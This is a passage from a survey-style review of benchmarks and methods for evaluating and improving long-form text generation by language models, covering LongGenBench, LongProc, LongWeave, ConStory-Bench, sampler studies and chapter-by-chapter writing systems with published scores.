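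Rajendhran and colleagues try to correct for this with a combined score. They convert quality to a scale from 0 to 100 and multiply it by the length ratio, or by its inverse if the story is too long. On the published averages, Gemma's quality score of 47.1 becomes 77, and multiplying by its length ratio of 0.36 gives 28. LongWriter-Zero-32B gets about 43, because its quality score of −41.2 converts to 44 and its average length is almost exactly what was requested. The correction, meant to penalize stories that are too short, therefore ranks a repetitive text above a decent fragment. A formula based on word counts can't determine which of the two a reader would think is better. Rajendhran and colleagues score each story separately, which may lower LongWriter-Zero's figure, since an average ratio near 1 can come from a mix of stories that are much too long and much too short.

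## Long outputs that can be checked against fixed rules

To measure more than length without relying on anyone's opinion, researchers set long tasks where every part of the answer is either right or wrong. If a model copies 300 products from a web page into a table, for example, a program can compare each row with the correct table. This rule-based scoring gives the same result every time, but it works only when the tester knows the right answer in advance, so it can't be used for a story, which has no right answer. Some of the tasks it can score resemble writing much more than others.

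### Two benchmarks called LongGenBench

The easiest way to get a long answer that a program can check is to ask many short questions at once. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LongGenBench*, did this with three existing tests: school math problems, exam questions in 57 subjects, and multiple-choice questions that need common sense. They put between 30 and 80 questions into one prompt and asked for all the answers in a single reply of up to 4,096 tokens. Then they compared the accuracy with what the same model scored when it answered questions separately. These are some of the results for the math problems, with 30 or 35 to a reply:

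| Model | Asked separately (%) | Answered in one reply (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.2 | 85.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 91.1 | 85.7 | 5.4 |
| ChatGLM4-9B | 79.6 | 68.8 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.1 | 75.6 | 15.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.1 | 55.3 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6 | 32.5 | 47.1 |

All 11 models did worse when they had to answer all the questions at once, and the size of the drop is hard to predict from their scores on separate questions. GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B tied on separate questions but scored ten points apart on the combined ones. ChatGLM4-9B and Llama-3-8B also tied on separate questions, but scored 36 points apart on the combined ones.

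To check whether the loss came from reading a longer prompt, Liu and colleagues gave two models all 35 problems but asked for the answer to only one, chosen at random. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 74.3%, almost as high as on separate questions and 19 points higher than when it wrote out all the answers. So its loss came from writing the long reply. Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose score had hardly dropped when it wrote out all the answers, scored 86.1%.

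Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from the first question in a reply to the last. The later questions may have been harder, rather than the model losing track, because the questions were sorted from shortest to longest and longer math problems are probably harder. The order clearly mattered for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 55.3% with the shortest questions first and 47.3% with the questions in their original order. The token limit may also have lowered accuracy, since 4,096 tokens for 35 problems leaves only about 117 tokens to work out each answer.

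Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025) gave the same name, *LongGenBench*, to a benchmark that is closer to writing. The model has to write a long text, such as a diary with an entry for each week of a year, in which certain things happen at specified points. Some instructions apply to a range of entries and others recur at fixed intervals. For example, the diary's writer might have to move house in week 9, be at sea from week 20 to week 24, and visit an aunt every sixth week. The grader splits the diary into weeks and checks each entry against the instructions for that week.

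He and colleagues used similar prompts in VOLTBench, including a day-by-day diary for a character named Jeff and a building described floor by floor.

A program can find week 9 in a diary, but deciding whether the entry describes a house move takes some understanding. Xiao and colleagues list a language model as this benchmark's grader. Yuhao Wu also led the position paper on long outputs, which cites the benchmark as evidence that models of the time struggled to stay coherent beyond 4,000 tokens.

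A diary can pass all these checks and still be poor. For example, it can include every required visit but call the aunt Anna in week 6 and Maria in week 42.

### Following a procedure for thousands of tokens

Ye, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *LongProc*, objected that both LongGenBenches string together independent problems, so that the parts of an answer don't depend on one another. They wanted outputs in which each step follows from the ones before. In their notation, X is the input, π is a procedure that the prompt explains in detail, and the correct step number i is

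yᵢ = π(X, y₁, y₂, …, yᵢ₋₁)

In other words, the input and the steps so far leave exactly one correct next step. LongProc has six tasks of this kind, at levels of roughly 500, 2,000 and 8,000 output tokens:

| Task | What the model writes | What the program checks | Average correct output at the top level (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page to table | one row for each item on the page | F1 over rows | 3,700 |
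| Pseudocode to code | a C++ program, translated line by line | whether the program passes its tests | not used at this level |
| Path traversal | a route from city to city, one step at a time | the whole route, exactly | 5,800 |
| Belief tracking | a log of where an object is and where a person thinks it is | the whole log, exactly | 7,900 |
| Countdown | a search for a sum that reaches a target number | the final answer | 6,500 |
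| Travel planning | a search for a trip that meets every condition | the final plan | 5,300 |

In an easy countdown problem, the numbers are 40, 19, 23 and 7, and the target is 29. The model has to try combinations in a set order, write down each attempt and go back when one fails, until it finds 40 + 19 = 59, 59 − 23 = 36 and 36 − 7 = 29. The program doesn't grade the thousands of tokens of search that come before the answer.

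Only the web page task has really long inputs, which average 38,000 tokens at the top level. In the other tasks the input averages 12,000 tokens or fewer, so LongProc is mostly a test of long output. Scores fell steeply with length for all 23 models, including these:

| Model | 500 tokens (%) | 2,000 tokens (%) | 8,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.2 | 79.4 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 83.4 | 38.1 |
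| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 83.7 | 70.4 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.6 | 57.5 | 24.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.4 | 57.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 20.7 | 5.3 |

Some of the fall occurs because a single wrong step loses all the points, so longer answers fail more often even if the model is equally good at every step. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes a 50-step route without a mistake 78% of the time, but a 200-step route only 37% of the time.

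Ye and colleagues got around this problem by cutting the correct answer into four equal parts, giving the model the correct text up to the start of one part, and scoring only what it wrote for that part. On path traversal and belief tracking, models still did worse on the later parts, even though the text they were given was correct. By then the model has to find its place among thousands of tokens of similar-looking steps, so part of the difficulty is in reading. Ye and colleagues found that models sometimes misremembered earlier information and sometimes reasoned badly from it.

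Training on long reasoning helped a lot with some tasks. On path traversal at 2,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B got 1% of the routes right, while the reasoning version of a Llama model of the same size got 90%. On the longest countdown problems, the reasoning model did worse because reasoning models often used up their 16,000 tokens before reaching an answer.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (November 2026), Roush, Nguyen and colleagues ran LongProc on six open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-27B and the older Llama-3.1-8B. The average score ranged from 23% to 31%, depending on the sampler, the rule for picking each next token from the model's probabilities.

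Those results used the default temperature of 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. When Roush and colleagues raised it to 1.5, the score with the widely used "top-p" sampler fell from 29% to 13%, while the score with a stricter sampler called "P-less" stayed at 31%. A LongProc score for an open model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature and sampler.

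The 2026 average covers all three output lengths and a smaller set of items, so it is not directly comparable with the scores in the table. It is also weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which can write 10,000 words on request, would presumably do far better than GPT-4o, though probably not perfectly.

### Starting from the answer key

A 6,000-token log of who believes what about an object's location has little practical use. Xiao and colleagues tried to make the tasks in their LongWeave benchmark more like real work while keeping them checkable. Testers usually start with a real document and write a checklist of what a good answer about it would include, but the checklist may be vague or incomplete. In LongWeave, a script first sets what the checker will look for, then generates the rest of the task to match.

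Each item consists of a verifier, which is the answer the checker looks for; a constraint, which is the part of the prompt that requires the model to give that answer; and the source material. For a sales report, the script first sets outcomes, such as one region missing its target and one salesperson doing unusually well. It then generates transactions that fit, calculates the true results and pairs each with a question, such as how many salespeople met their targets. The model receives the table of transactions and about 20 questions, and has to write a management report that answers all of them.

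Here are the seven tasks, with the best score that any model achieved on each:

| Task | What the model has to write | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | a life story that includes every fact on a list | 89.3 |
| Sales report | a report that answers set questions about a table | 35.7 |
| News article | an article that includes set statements, corrected to Associated Press style | 31.8 |
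| Paragraph reordering | a shuffled document in the right order | 91.5 |
| Code fixing | a Python file that runs and has no style errors | 70.1 |
| Dictionary | random keys and values, with one given pair in a given position | 60.1 |
| State machine | a step-by-step log of a simple machine's states | 33.1 |

Most tasks have more than one sub-score, and LongWeave combines them with the harmonic mean, as ATLAS does for its overall score. For n sub-scores s₁ to sₙ, this is

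H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Suppose a news article includes 90% of the required statements but gets only 20% for style. The harmonic mean is 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.2) = 0.33, while the ordinary average is 0.55. If either sub-score is zero, the result is zero. A model therefore can't score well by copying the statements into the article without correcting them. Xiao and colleagues print a sample output in which the model copied a faulty sentence unchanged, leaving two statements joined by a comma. The news scores are low partly because of this formula, so a best score of 31.8% doesn't mean that two thirds of each article was wrong.

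LongWeave's answer key also has weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote both the faulty statements and their corrections for the news task, and the style guide in the prompt contradicts itself. Under its rule, the word after a colon is capitalized only if it is a proper noun or starts a complete sentence, but the guide gives "The following: Rules." as a correct example. Four of the seven tasks also need a language model as judge, and one small model's news score ranged from 10 to 29 depending on the judge.

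### What LongWeave found

Xiao and colleagues tested 23 models on 5,600 items each, with 200 items for every task at each of four target lengths. The table shows six of them. The last column gives the average length of what they wrote when the target was 8,000:

| Model | Score at 1,000 (%) | Score at 8,000 (%) | Average score (%) | Average length at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 42.3 | 54.6 | 1,558 |
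| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.8 | 42.1 | 50.9 | 1,780 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4 | 35.8 | 50.4 | 2,385 |
| o3-mini | 62.1 | 30.7 | 48.0 | 2,948 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 56.2 | 25.0 | 42.3 | 948 |
| LongWriter-glm4-9B | 24.6 | 18.5 | 21.7 | 3,277 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, 54.56%. The leading models' scores fell from about 60% at the shortest length to about 40% or less at the longest. These results date from October 2025, when some of the models were already old, and stronger models have since replaced all of them.

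The scores at 8,000 are for much shorter outputs. The last column shows that no model's outputs averaged half the target length, and DeepSeek-R1's averaged less than a fifth. Most models may also have been unable to reach the target. Xiao and colleagues describe it in tokens, but the prompts they print for the shortest level ask for around 1,024 words. If the prompts for the longest level asked for 8,192 words, a full-length reply would have taken about 11,000 tokens, and the testers capped most models at 8,192 tokens.

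The drop between the two levels also can't be attributed to writing alone, because the scripts make the material grow with the target length. A longer sales report comes with more transactions to read and more questions to answer, so a model might lose points by misreading the table, miscalculating a total or forgetting a question.

LongWriter-glm4-9B, which Bai and colleagues trained to write 10,000 words or more in a single reply, wrote the longest texts in the table but averaged only 21.71%, lower than ordinary models of similar size such as Qwen2.5-7B (30.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (30.6%). It scored 67% on biographies, but only 14% on paragraph reordering and under 5% on both the dictionary and the state machine. Its training on long articles and stories would not have taught it to keep a log. Versions of two Qwen models with million-token context windows scored about the same overall as the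 ordinary versions.

### How the outputs fail

To find out what goes wrong, Xiao and colleagues looked at 1,400 outputs from one model, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. GPT-5 sorted the failures into types, and people checked its labels:

| Type of failure | Count | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the easy instructions and skips harder ones | 375 | 30.4 |
| Never finishes its reasoning | 210 | 17.0 |
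| Drifts from the instructions as the text gets longer | 172 | 14.0 |
| Leaves out required facts | 156 | 12.7 |
| Misses the requested length | 153 | 12.4 |
| Miscalculates | 123 | 10.0 |
| Makes up facts | 27 | 2.2 |
| Repeats itself or loops | 17 | 1.4 |

The percentages are shares of the 1,233 failures, not of the 1,400 outputs. In the 210 cases where the reasoning never finished, the model often copied large parts of the input into its reasoning until it had too little room left for the answer. These cases are better evidence about smaller reasoning models than about long writing, since DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger, had the best average of all 23.

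Skipped instructions are a more worrying failure for anyone who wants a model to follow a plan when writing something long, because the output can look complete until the reader checks it against the request.

LongWeave's low figure for looping may not hold for other long texts, because its tasks give the model something new to write in nearly every line and let it stop when it has finished. Roush and colleagues made ten open models write 16,000-token stories without letting them stop early. At the default temperature, with most of the samplers tested, at least 95% of the stories ended in a loop. Loops were much less common when the models could stop on their own.

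Made-up facts may be rare in the table for a similar reason. Models were given most of the facts and had little need to invent more, whereas a novelist has to invent nearly everything.

### Which of these tasks are writing

All six LongProc tasks and LongWeave's dictionary and state machine tasks are long bookkeeping exercises. The model has to keep its place, apply a rule and format the result correctly, thousands of times if necessary. In the sample state machine, each state depends on the one before, so an early error makes the following lines wrong until another error happens to cancel it. With tools, a model could write a short program and get the whole log right, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the contradictory memos. A writer needs some of the same care, but nobody could write a program that keeps a plot consistent in the same way.

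Code fixing and paragraph reordering require more understanding, but the model works on text that already exists. Liu and colleagues' lists of answers aren't connected text. Among these tasks, the model writes connected prose only in Wu and colleagues' diaries and plans and in LongWeave's biographies, sales reports and news articles.

In the biography task, the judge is told to check only whether each fact is present, "not the writing style or fluency". Xiao and colleagues say that the task penalizes made-up information, but the prompt they print has no instruction to look for it. A biography that stated every fact on the list and then contradicted half of them could therefore get full marks.

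The facts can be absurd. In the printed example, an ambassador named Cathy Allen takes part in a "Major Promotion" in 1821 and writes a manifesto about e-markets in 1874. The list also includes people born in 1961 and 1979. No sensible life story could connect these facts, but a model can score 100% by mentioning each one, without questioning the dates as a careful biographer would.

Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it. A model that omits a required fact, or loses its place in a route when every earlier step is correct, will probably also lose track of things in a long report. Passing shows that the model followed instructions over a few thousand tokens, but not that the result was well organized or worth reading. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that LongWeave covers little creative work, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking a text segment by segment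 suits structured outputs better than narrative.

More careful checklists would not remove this limit, because a checklist can only contain what the tester knew before the model started writing. In a long story, the model invents most of the facts that later chapters must be consistent with as it writes the earlier ones.

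## Consistency and quality from the first page to the last

Suppose a model writes a 10,000-word story about a harbor pilot named Ines. She is 34 when the story opens in March and 41 when it ends that April. Her uncle dies in the second chapter but phones her in the ninth. The first chapter spends a page on a locked trunk that never comes up again. By the end, every scene closes with Ines looking out at the water.

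Each of these pages could be fine by itself, and the faults appear only when a reader compares pages that are far apart. Neither a test of short texts nor a checklist written in advance can find these faults.

Researchers measure two kinds of problems. One is consistency errors, such as Ines's second age, where a passage contradicts something established earlier. The other is a decline in writing quality as the text grows, which can happen even if the facts stay consistent.

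### How ConStory-Bench finds contradictions

ConStory-Bench, which *Lost in Stories* introduced in March 2026, looks for consistency errors. The researchers collected stories and writing requests from seven public sources, including the original LongBench. OpenAI's model o4-mini then turned each one into a prompt for a new story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. After removing near-duplicates and weak prompts, the team had 2,000 prompts of four types:

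| Type | Prompts | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 751 | write a story from a minimal premise |
| Continuation | 432 | carry on from an opening |
| Expansion | 422 | develop a fairly complete plot outline |
| Completion | 395 | fill in the middle between a set beginning and a set ending |

The types may differ less in practice than their names suggest. The sample continuation prompt describes a plot about two online gamers and a prank and specifies the scene to start with, but it contains no opening to continue.

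The researchers sort errors into five categories with 19 types. The examples here are from the invented story about Ines:

| Category | Types of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causes, abandoned plot threads | the trunk never comes up again |
| Characters | memory, knowledge, changing skills, forgotten abilities | Ines introduces herself to a man she trained |
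| World and setting | broken rules of the story's world, ignored social norms, geography | her uncle phones after his funeral |
| Facts and details | appearance, names, numbers | Ines is 34, then 41 |
| Narration and style | point of view, tone, style | "she" turns into "I" in the middle of a scene |

ConStory-Checker, a program that also runs on o4-mini, looks for these errors. It goes through a story once for each category, pulls out passages that might conflict, and compares them in pairs. For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions and the reason they conflict. In a trial, it found 550 of 1,000 planted errors, so its counts are probably too low.

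The checker can also flag things that aren't mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate contradictions, such as a surprise ending that overturns what the reader believed. In one of their examples, a narrator who lives under a ruined opera house recalls a night when it was full of people. The checker counted this as a contradiction, but it looks like an ordinary flashback.

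### Errors per 10,000 words

A longer story gives a model more chances to contradict itself, so the researchers divide the number of errors by the length. For a story with e errors and w words, the consistency error density is

CED = e / (w / 10,000)

A model's score is the average over its stories, and lower is better. The paper illustrates the measure with five stories:

| Story | Words | Errors | Errors per 10,000 words |
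|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 1.43. The paper's worked example gives 1.83 because it pools the stories, dividing the total of six errors by the total of 32,800 words. The published overall scores are consistent with averaging the stories' separate scores. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.15 errors per story and wrote 3,724 words on average. Pooling its stories would give 0.40, but its published score is 0.541.

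The choice matters because averaging gives very short stories a lot of weight. A single error in a 500-word story scores 20, the same as 20 errors in a 10,000-word story.

Stories 4 and 5 both score zero, though one is ten times as long as the other. The researchers therefore added a second measure, which ranks the models on each prompt by w / (1 + e), where w is the word count and e is the number of errors, and then averages the ranks. A 10,000-word story with one error thus ties with a 5,000-word story with no errors.

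### Results by model

These are some of the results:

| Model | Average length (words) | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| GLM-4.6 | 4,949 | 0.18 | 0.528 |
| LongWriter-Zero-32B | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 3,227 | 0.34 | 1.300 |
| LongAlign-13B | 1,624 | 0.20 | 3.664 |

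GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5 wrote seven times as much. For most models, errors of fact and detail were the most common, followed by errors of timeline and plot. Most models had a higher error density when they wrote from a minimal premise than on other types of prompt, but GPT-5 had its highest error density on completion prompts.

LongWriter-Zero came third on the ranking measure, behind GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it wrote so much. Rajendhran and colleagues found the same model's stories repetitive. Repetitive text seldom contradicts itself, so a consistency score can't detect the repetition.

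The checker found nothing wrong in more than nine out of ten of GPT-5's stories, but this doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved, because error counts depend heavily on the checker. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had newer models write 10,000-word stories from 100 of the same prompts, with a different judge and revised instructions. Like ConStory-Bench's released code, they counted each of the 19 error types at most once per story. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.4 errors per 10,000 words, 48 times GPT-5's score. A newer model from the same company is very unlikely to be that much less consistent, so error densities are comparable only within a study.

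### Do errors pile up as the story grows?

ConStory-Bench found that consistency errors rose roughly in proportion to a story's length, so longer stories had more errors but a similar density. The correlation between length and errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Errors would have risen faster if models were equally likely to contradict themselves on every pair of sentences. A story of 500 sentences has about 125,000 pairs and a story of 1,000 has about 500,000, so doubling the length would have roughly quadrupled the errors.

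Some of this steadiness may come from the checker, because a judge overlooks more errors when it reads a very long story. Wan and Chen had a judge check complete stories written by an early version of their own system. It found 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. From the shortest stories to the longest, the number of contradictions found per word fell by half. Taken at face value, this would mean that models become more consistent the more they write.

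Wan and Chen therefore had the judge report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, using the whole story before that as evidence. The judge then searches about the same amount of text for errors whatever the story's length. The method tests only the end of a long story, but that is where the model has the most earlier text to stay consistent with.

The positions of the errors in ConStory-Bench also give little sign that models lose track late in a story. The researchers concluded that contradictions tend to appear around the middle. For six of the seven error types with published positions, the original fact came 20% to 24% of the way through on average, and the contradiction came at 34% to 49%. If contradictions were placed at random in the text after a fact at 22%, they would average 61%. They come earlier than that, either because models make more of these errors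 early on or because the checker reads the opening more thoroughly. The seventh type, a muddled point of view, usually appears within a few hundred words.

The typical gap between a fact and its contradiction is about a quarter of the story. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,250 words, or 3,000 tokens, a tiny part of a modern context window. Earlier sections described models that find a single sentence among 100,000 tokens. So when a model gives Ines a second age, the first is still in its input, and the model could almost certainly report it if a user asked. When writing the story, though, the model has no question directing it to the earlier age, so it has to identify unprompted that its next sentence depends on an earlier one.

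The researchers tested whether a model is more uncertain when it makes errors. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In two small Qwen models, passages with errors had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the stories as a whole. They suggest that a program could use high entropy as a signal to stop and check. This comparison is weak because contradictions often involve names, ages and dates, which are hard to predict even when they are right. Comparing errors with correct passages of the same kind would be fairer.

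### Forcing a model to write 16,000 tokens

Roush and colleagues studied how prose changes with position in 16,000-token stories by ten open models that were unable to stop early. The models had between 1 and 120 billion parameters and wrote from eight premises, one per genre. The prompt asked for a complete novel of at least 30,000 words, though 16,000 tokens is only about 12,000 words. A language model then scored 1,500-token passages from fixed depths in the stories on a scale of 1 to 10.

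At the default temperature of 1, with the common top-p sampler, the average score fell from 5.2 in the first stretch to 2.5 in the last. Other samplers that cut off unlikely tokens gave nearly the same result, and so did a second run. In some variations the fall was smaller or started from a higher level:

| Test, with top-p at temperature 1 | First stretch | Last stretch | Share ending in a loop |
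|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models, unable to stop | 5.2 | 2.5 | 95% |
| Six newer models, unable to stop | 7.0 | 4.2 | 69% |
| Most of the first ten, able to stop, then told to continue | 5.6 | 4.2 | 50% |
| Six models writing non-fiction, unable to stop | 6.3 | 3.3 | 83% |

Preventing a model from stopping probably exaggerates the fall. A model trained mostly on short replies might end its story after 3,000 words. If the program blocks the end marker, the model has to write 9,000 more words, which its training has hardly prepared it to do, and it can easily fill the space by repeating itself. The late scores then partly measure how a model continues a story it has already finished.

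The third row shows a check on this, in which the models could stop at any point, but the program sent "Continue." each time until they had written 16,000 tokens. The decline shrank from 2.7 points to 1.4. The test is still artificial, because a model that has finished its story must invent a reason to go on, whereas writers normally know roughly how long a story will be and save some material for the end. When models wrote shorter pieces and could stop normally, about nine in ten texts had no loops or incoherent stretches.

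Repetition doesn't explain the whole fall. When Roush and colleagues also added a penalty for repeated phrases, the share of stories that ended in a loop dropped from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but the quality scores moved by no more than 0.2 points.

The sampler mattered mainly at high temperatures, although the paper's title calls long generation a sampling problem. At a temperature of 2, stories written with top-p were gibberish from the first paragraph, while those written with a stricter sampler scored as well as usual. At a temperature of 1, the choice of sampler hardly mattered, and quality still fell. The experiment covered only open models, because companies with closed models don't let users control the sampler. It provides no direct evidence about GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

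### Keeping a record of the story

A novelist might keep notes on each character's age, who knows what, and which promises to the reader are still open. Several programs now make a model do the same. In the system that Wan and Chen built, the model first writes a chapter-by-chapter outline, which then stays fixed. It writes each chapter without seeing the text of the earlier ones. Instead it gets the outline and a record with three parts:

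- the current state of each character, including location, goals, knowledge, possessions and condition
- past events that the outline doesn't mention and that might matter later
- promises that the story still has to keep, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question

If the model needs an exact detail, it can reread or search earlier chapters. After each chapter, the model updates the record. The program also rejects any chapter whose word count misses its target by more than 20%.

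For the story about Ines, the record would list her age, the uncle's death and the unopened trunk. The trunk would stay on the list of promises until a chapter dealt with it.

Wan and Chen compared this with two simpler methods. In one, the model writes the whole story in a single reply. In the other, it follows the same outline but replaces the record with a summary that it rewrites after every chapter. A DeepSeek model judged both consistency and quality. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words, counting every one reported, and quality scores out of 10:

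| Model and method | Contradictions, 10,000-word stories | Contradictions, 100,000-word stories | Quality, 10,000 words | Quality, 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, single reply | 9.3 | not tested | 8.7 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single reply | 8.0 | not tested | 9.2 | not tested |
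| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 9.2 |

At 10,000 words, the record helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash a lot but helped GPT-5.6 Luna no more than a summary did. At 100,000 words, texts written with the record had fewer contradictions than texts written with a summary, by 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 23% for Luna. Each time the model rewrites a summary, it loses small details that a later chapter may need. The largest gains were in these details. At 100,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's errors in characters' memories and appearance halved, and its errors in names fell from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words.

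The list of promises was less successful, and evidently didn't make Luna more likely to resolve plot threads. At 100,000 words, Luna abandoned 1.90 threads per 10,000 words with the record and 1.94 with the summary. Both figures are inflated in the same way, because the judge looks for abandoned threads in the whole story but the formula divides by the length of the ending only.

The quality scores stayed level from 10,000 to 100,000 words, which seems to conflict with the fall that Roush and colleagues measured. But the program has the model write one chapter at a time, and no chapter is long enough for the prose to decay much. A 10,000-word story has 10 chapters of about 1,000 words each, and a 100,000-word story has 40 of about 2,500. The judge also gives one set of scores to the whole book, and most scores are already close to 9, so a dull stretch in the middle might not show.

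### How much of the credit belongs to the program

Every method that reached 100,000 words wrote the book in chapters, so the length is due to the program. Single replies were unreliable even at 10,000 words. Only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts came within 20% of the requested length, compared with 74% of Luna's.

The results at 10,000 words roughly separate the effect of the record from the effect of the model. Switching from a single reply to the record cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's contradictions by 31% and Luna's by 14%. Switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Luna with a single reply also cut them by 14%, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the record was more consistent than Luna without it. Changing the model mattered more for quality, adding 0.53 points to the single-reply score, while the record added 0.29 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.03 for Luna.

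Like the record, the program's tools for rereading earlier chapters help reduce contradictions. In a test at 20,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full system had 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.4 without the record and 9.8 without the rereading tools. Without the record, the model reread and searched more often, 53 times per story instead of 31, but still made more errors.

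Reading ability clearly helps a model keep a long text consistent, because the model has to find an old fact and use it correctly. But Luna read earlier chapters fewer than four times per 10,000-word story and almost never searched, relying mostly on the record.

*ConWriter* is stricter. It writes a story scene by scene, and before each scene it lists what must already be true, what must change and what must stay the same. If Ines is at sea, a scene in her kitchen can't begin until she has come home. The program then checks the draft, has the model rewrite only the faulty sentences, and adds the scene to its memory only if it passes.

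The researchers tested three models on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts, with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. These are the average numbers of errors per 10,000 words, as counted by ConStory-Checker:

| Minimum length (words) | Written directly | With ConWriter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 68% |
| 12,000 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 51% |

Some of the reported percentage reductions rest on very few errors. With a 3,000-word minimum, the paper reports that ConWriter reduced error density by 79% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The published averages imply that the checker found one error in the 20 stories generated directly and one in the 20 that used ConWriter. The ConWriter error was in a story of about 14,000 words, nearly five times the minimum, so the same number of errors gave a lower density.

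The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are more convincing. By the same calculation, its errors fell from about ten to one in 3,000-word stories and from 16 to eight in 12,000-word stories. The benefit shrank as stories got longer, so it may be smaller still for novels.

The improvement also makes writing much more expensive. On five of the prompts, ConWriter used 3 to 13 times as many tokens per story as direct writing. Wan and Chen's system cost about $0.17 for a 10,000-word story, compared with $0.02 for a single reply. A 100,000-word story cost $1.32.

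ConWriter's evaluation doesn't measure quality. A program that rejects every scene with a possible contradiction could push a model toward safe, uneventful scenes, and the error density would fall. Wan and Chen did measure quality and found no such loss.

### Training a model on whole books

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) at Pageshift Entertainment argue that a text can be consistent and still be poor fiction. In their view, developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and direct, whereas novels depend on deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators. Assistants therefore tend to explain their characters' motives too fully and resolve conflicts too soon.

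Their remedy is to train a model on human novels, each paired with a plan. They took about 6,000 out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg and used language models to derive the plans from the finished text. The pipeline splits each chapter into scenes and summarizes them in short bullet points. The plan also includes scores from 0 to 100 for each scene on seven qualities, including action, dialogue and pacing. The pipeline then builds chapter summaries from the scenes, and a description of the whole book from the chapters. Finally, it writes a request that a user might have made for such a book.

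Training runs in the opposite direction, so the model gets the request, writes the plan from the general description down to the scenes, and then has to produce the original author's text. It learns to plan as part of writing, whereas in Wan and Chen's system a program prompts the model for the outline and enforces it. The final text it learns to imitate is always human prose, unlike LongWriter's training examples, which GPT-4o wrote.

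Zierstek and colleagues compared their model with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the strongest general models of early 2026, and report that it beat both on writing quality. They also analyzed how well it followed the request and its own plan, and list better adherence to both as future work. They describe consistency over long texts as a remaining challenge. The result, which comes from the company that built the model, supports the idea that training on fiction improves prose, but it is not evidence that the model can stay consistent across a whole book.

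The study's argument also makes the consistency scores harder to interpret. If a character lies about her age in chapter two and the truth comes out in chapter eight, ConStory-Checker may record a factual error. A model that learned from novels to use unreliable narrators could therefore get a worse consistency score for doing what novelists do on purpose.

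## Who can judge the quality of a long text

If a character in a novel gives an age in chapter four that contradicts an earlier one, only a reader can tell whether the author made a mistake or the character is lying. LongBench v2 doesn't need a reader for grading because its questions are multiple choice. People wrote and checked the answer key in advance, so a program can grade any number of models by comparing their answers with the key.

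Nobody can write an answer key for a story, because thousands of very different stories would satisfy the same request, and a good one may do something the person who asked for it never imagined. A person or a program therefore has to judge each new text after it is written.

### Six ways to grade 10,000 words

Researchers have tried six main methods, and each has blind spots in a story of this length:

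| Method | What the grader does | What it misses in a 10,000-word story |
|---|---|---|
| Reference overlap | counts words shared with a reference text, as ROUGE-L does | nearly everything, since two good stories on one premise share few phrases |
| Checklist | checks whether listed items are present | anything the tester did not list, including facts the writer invented |
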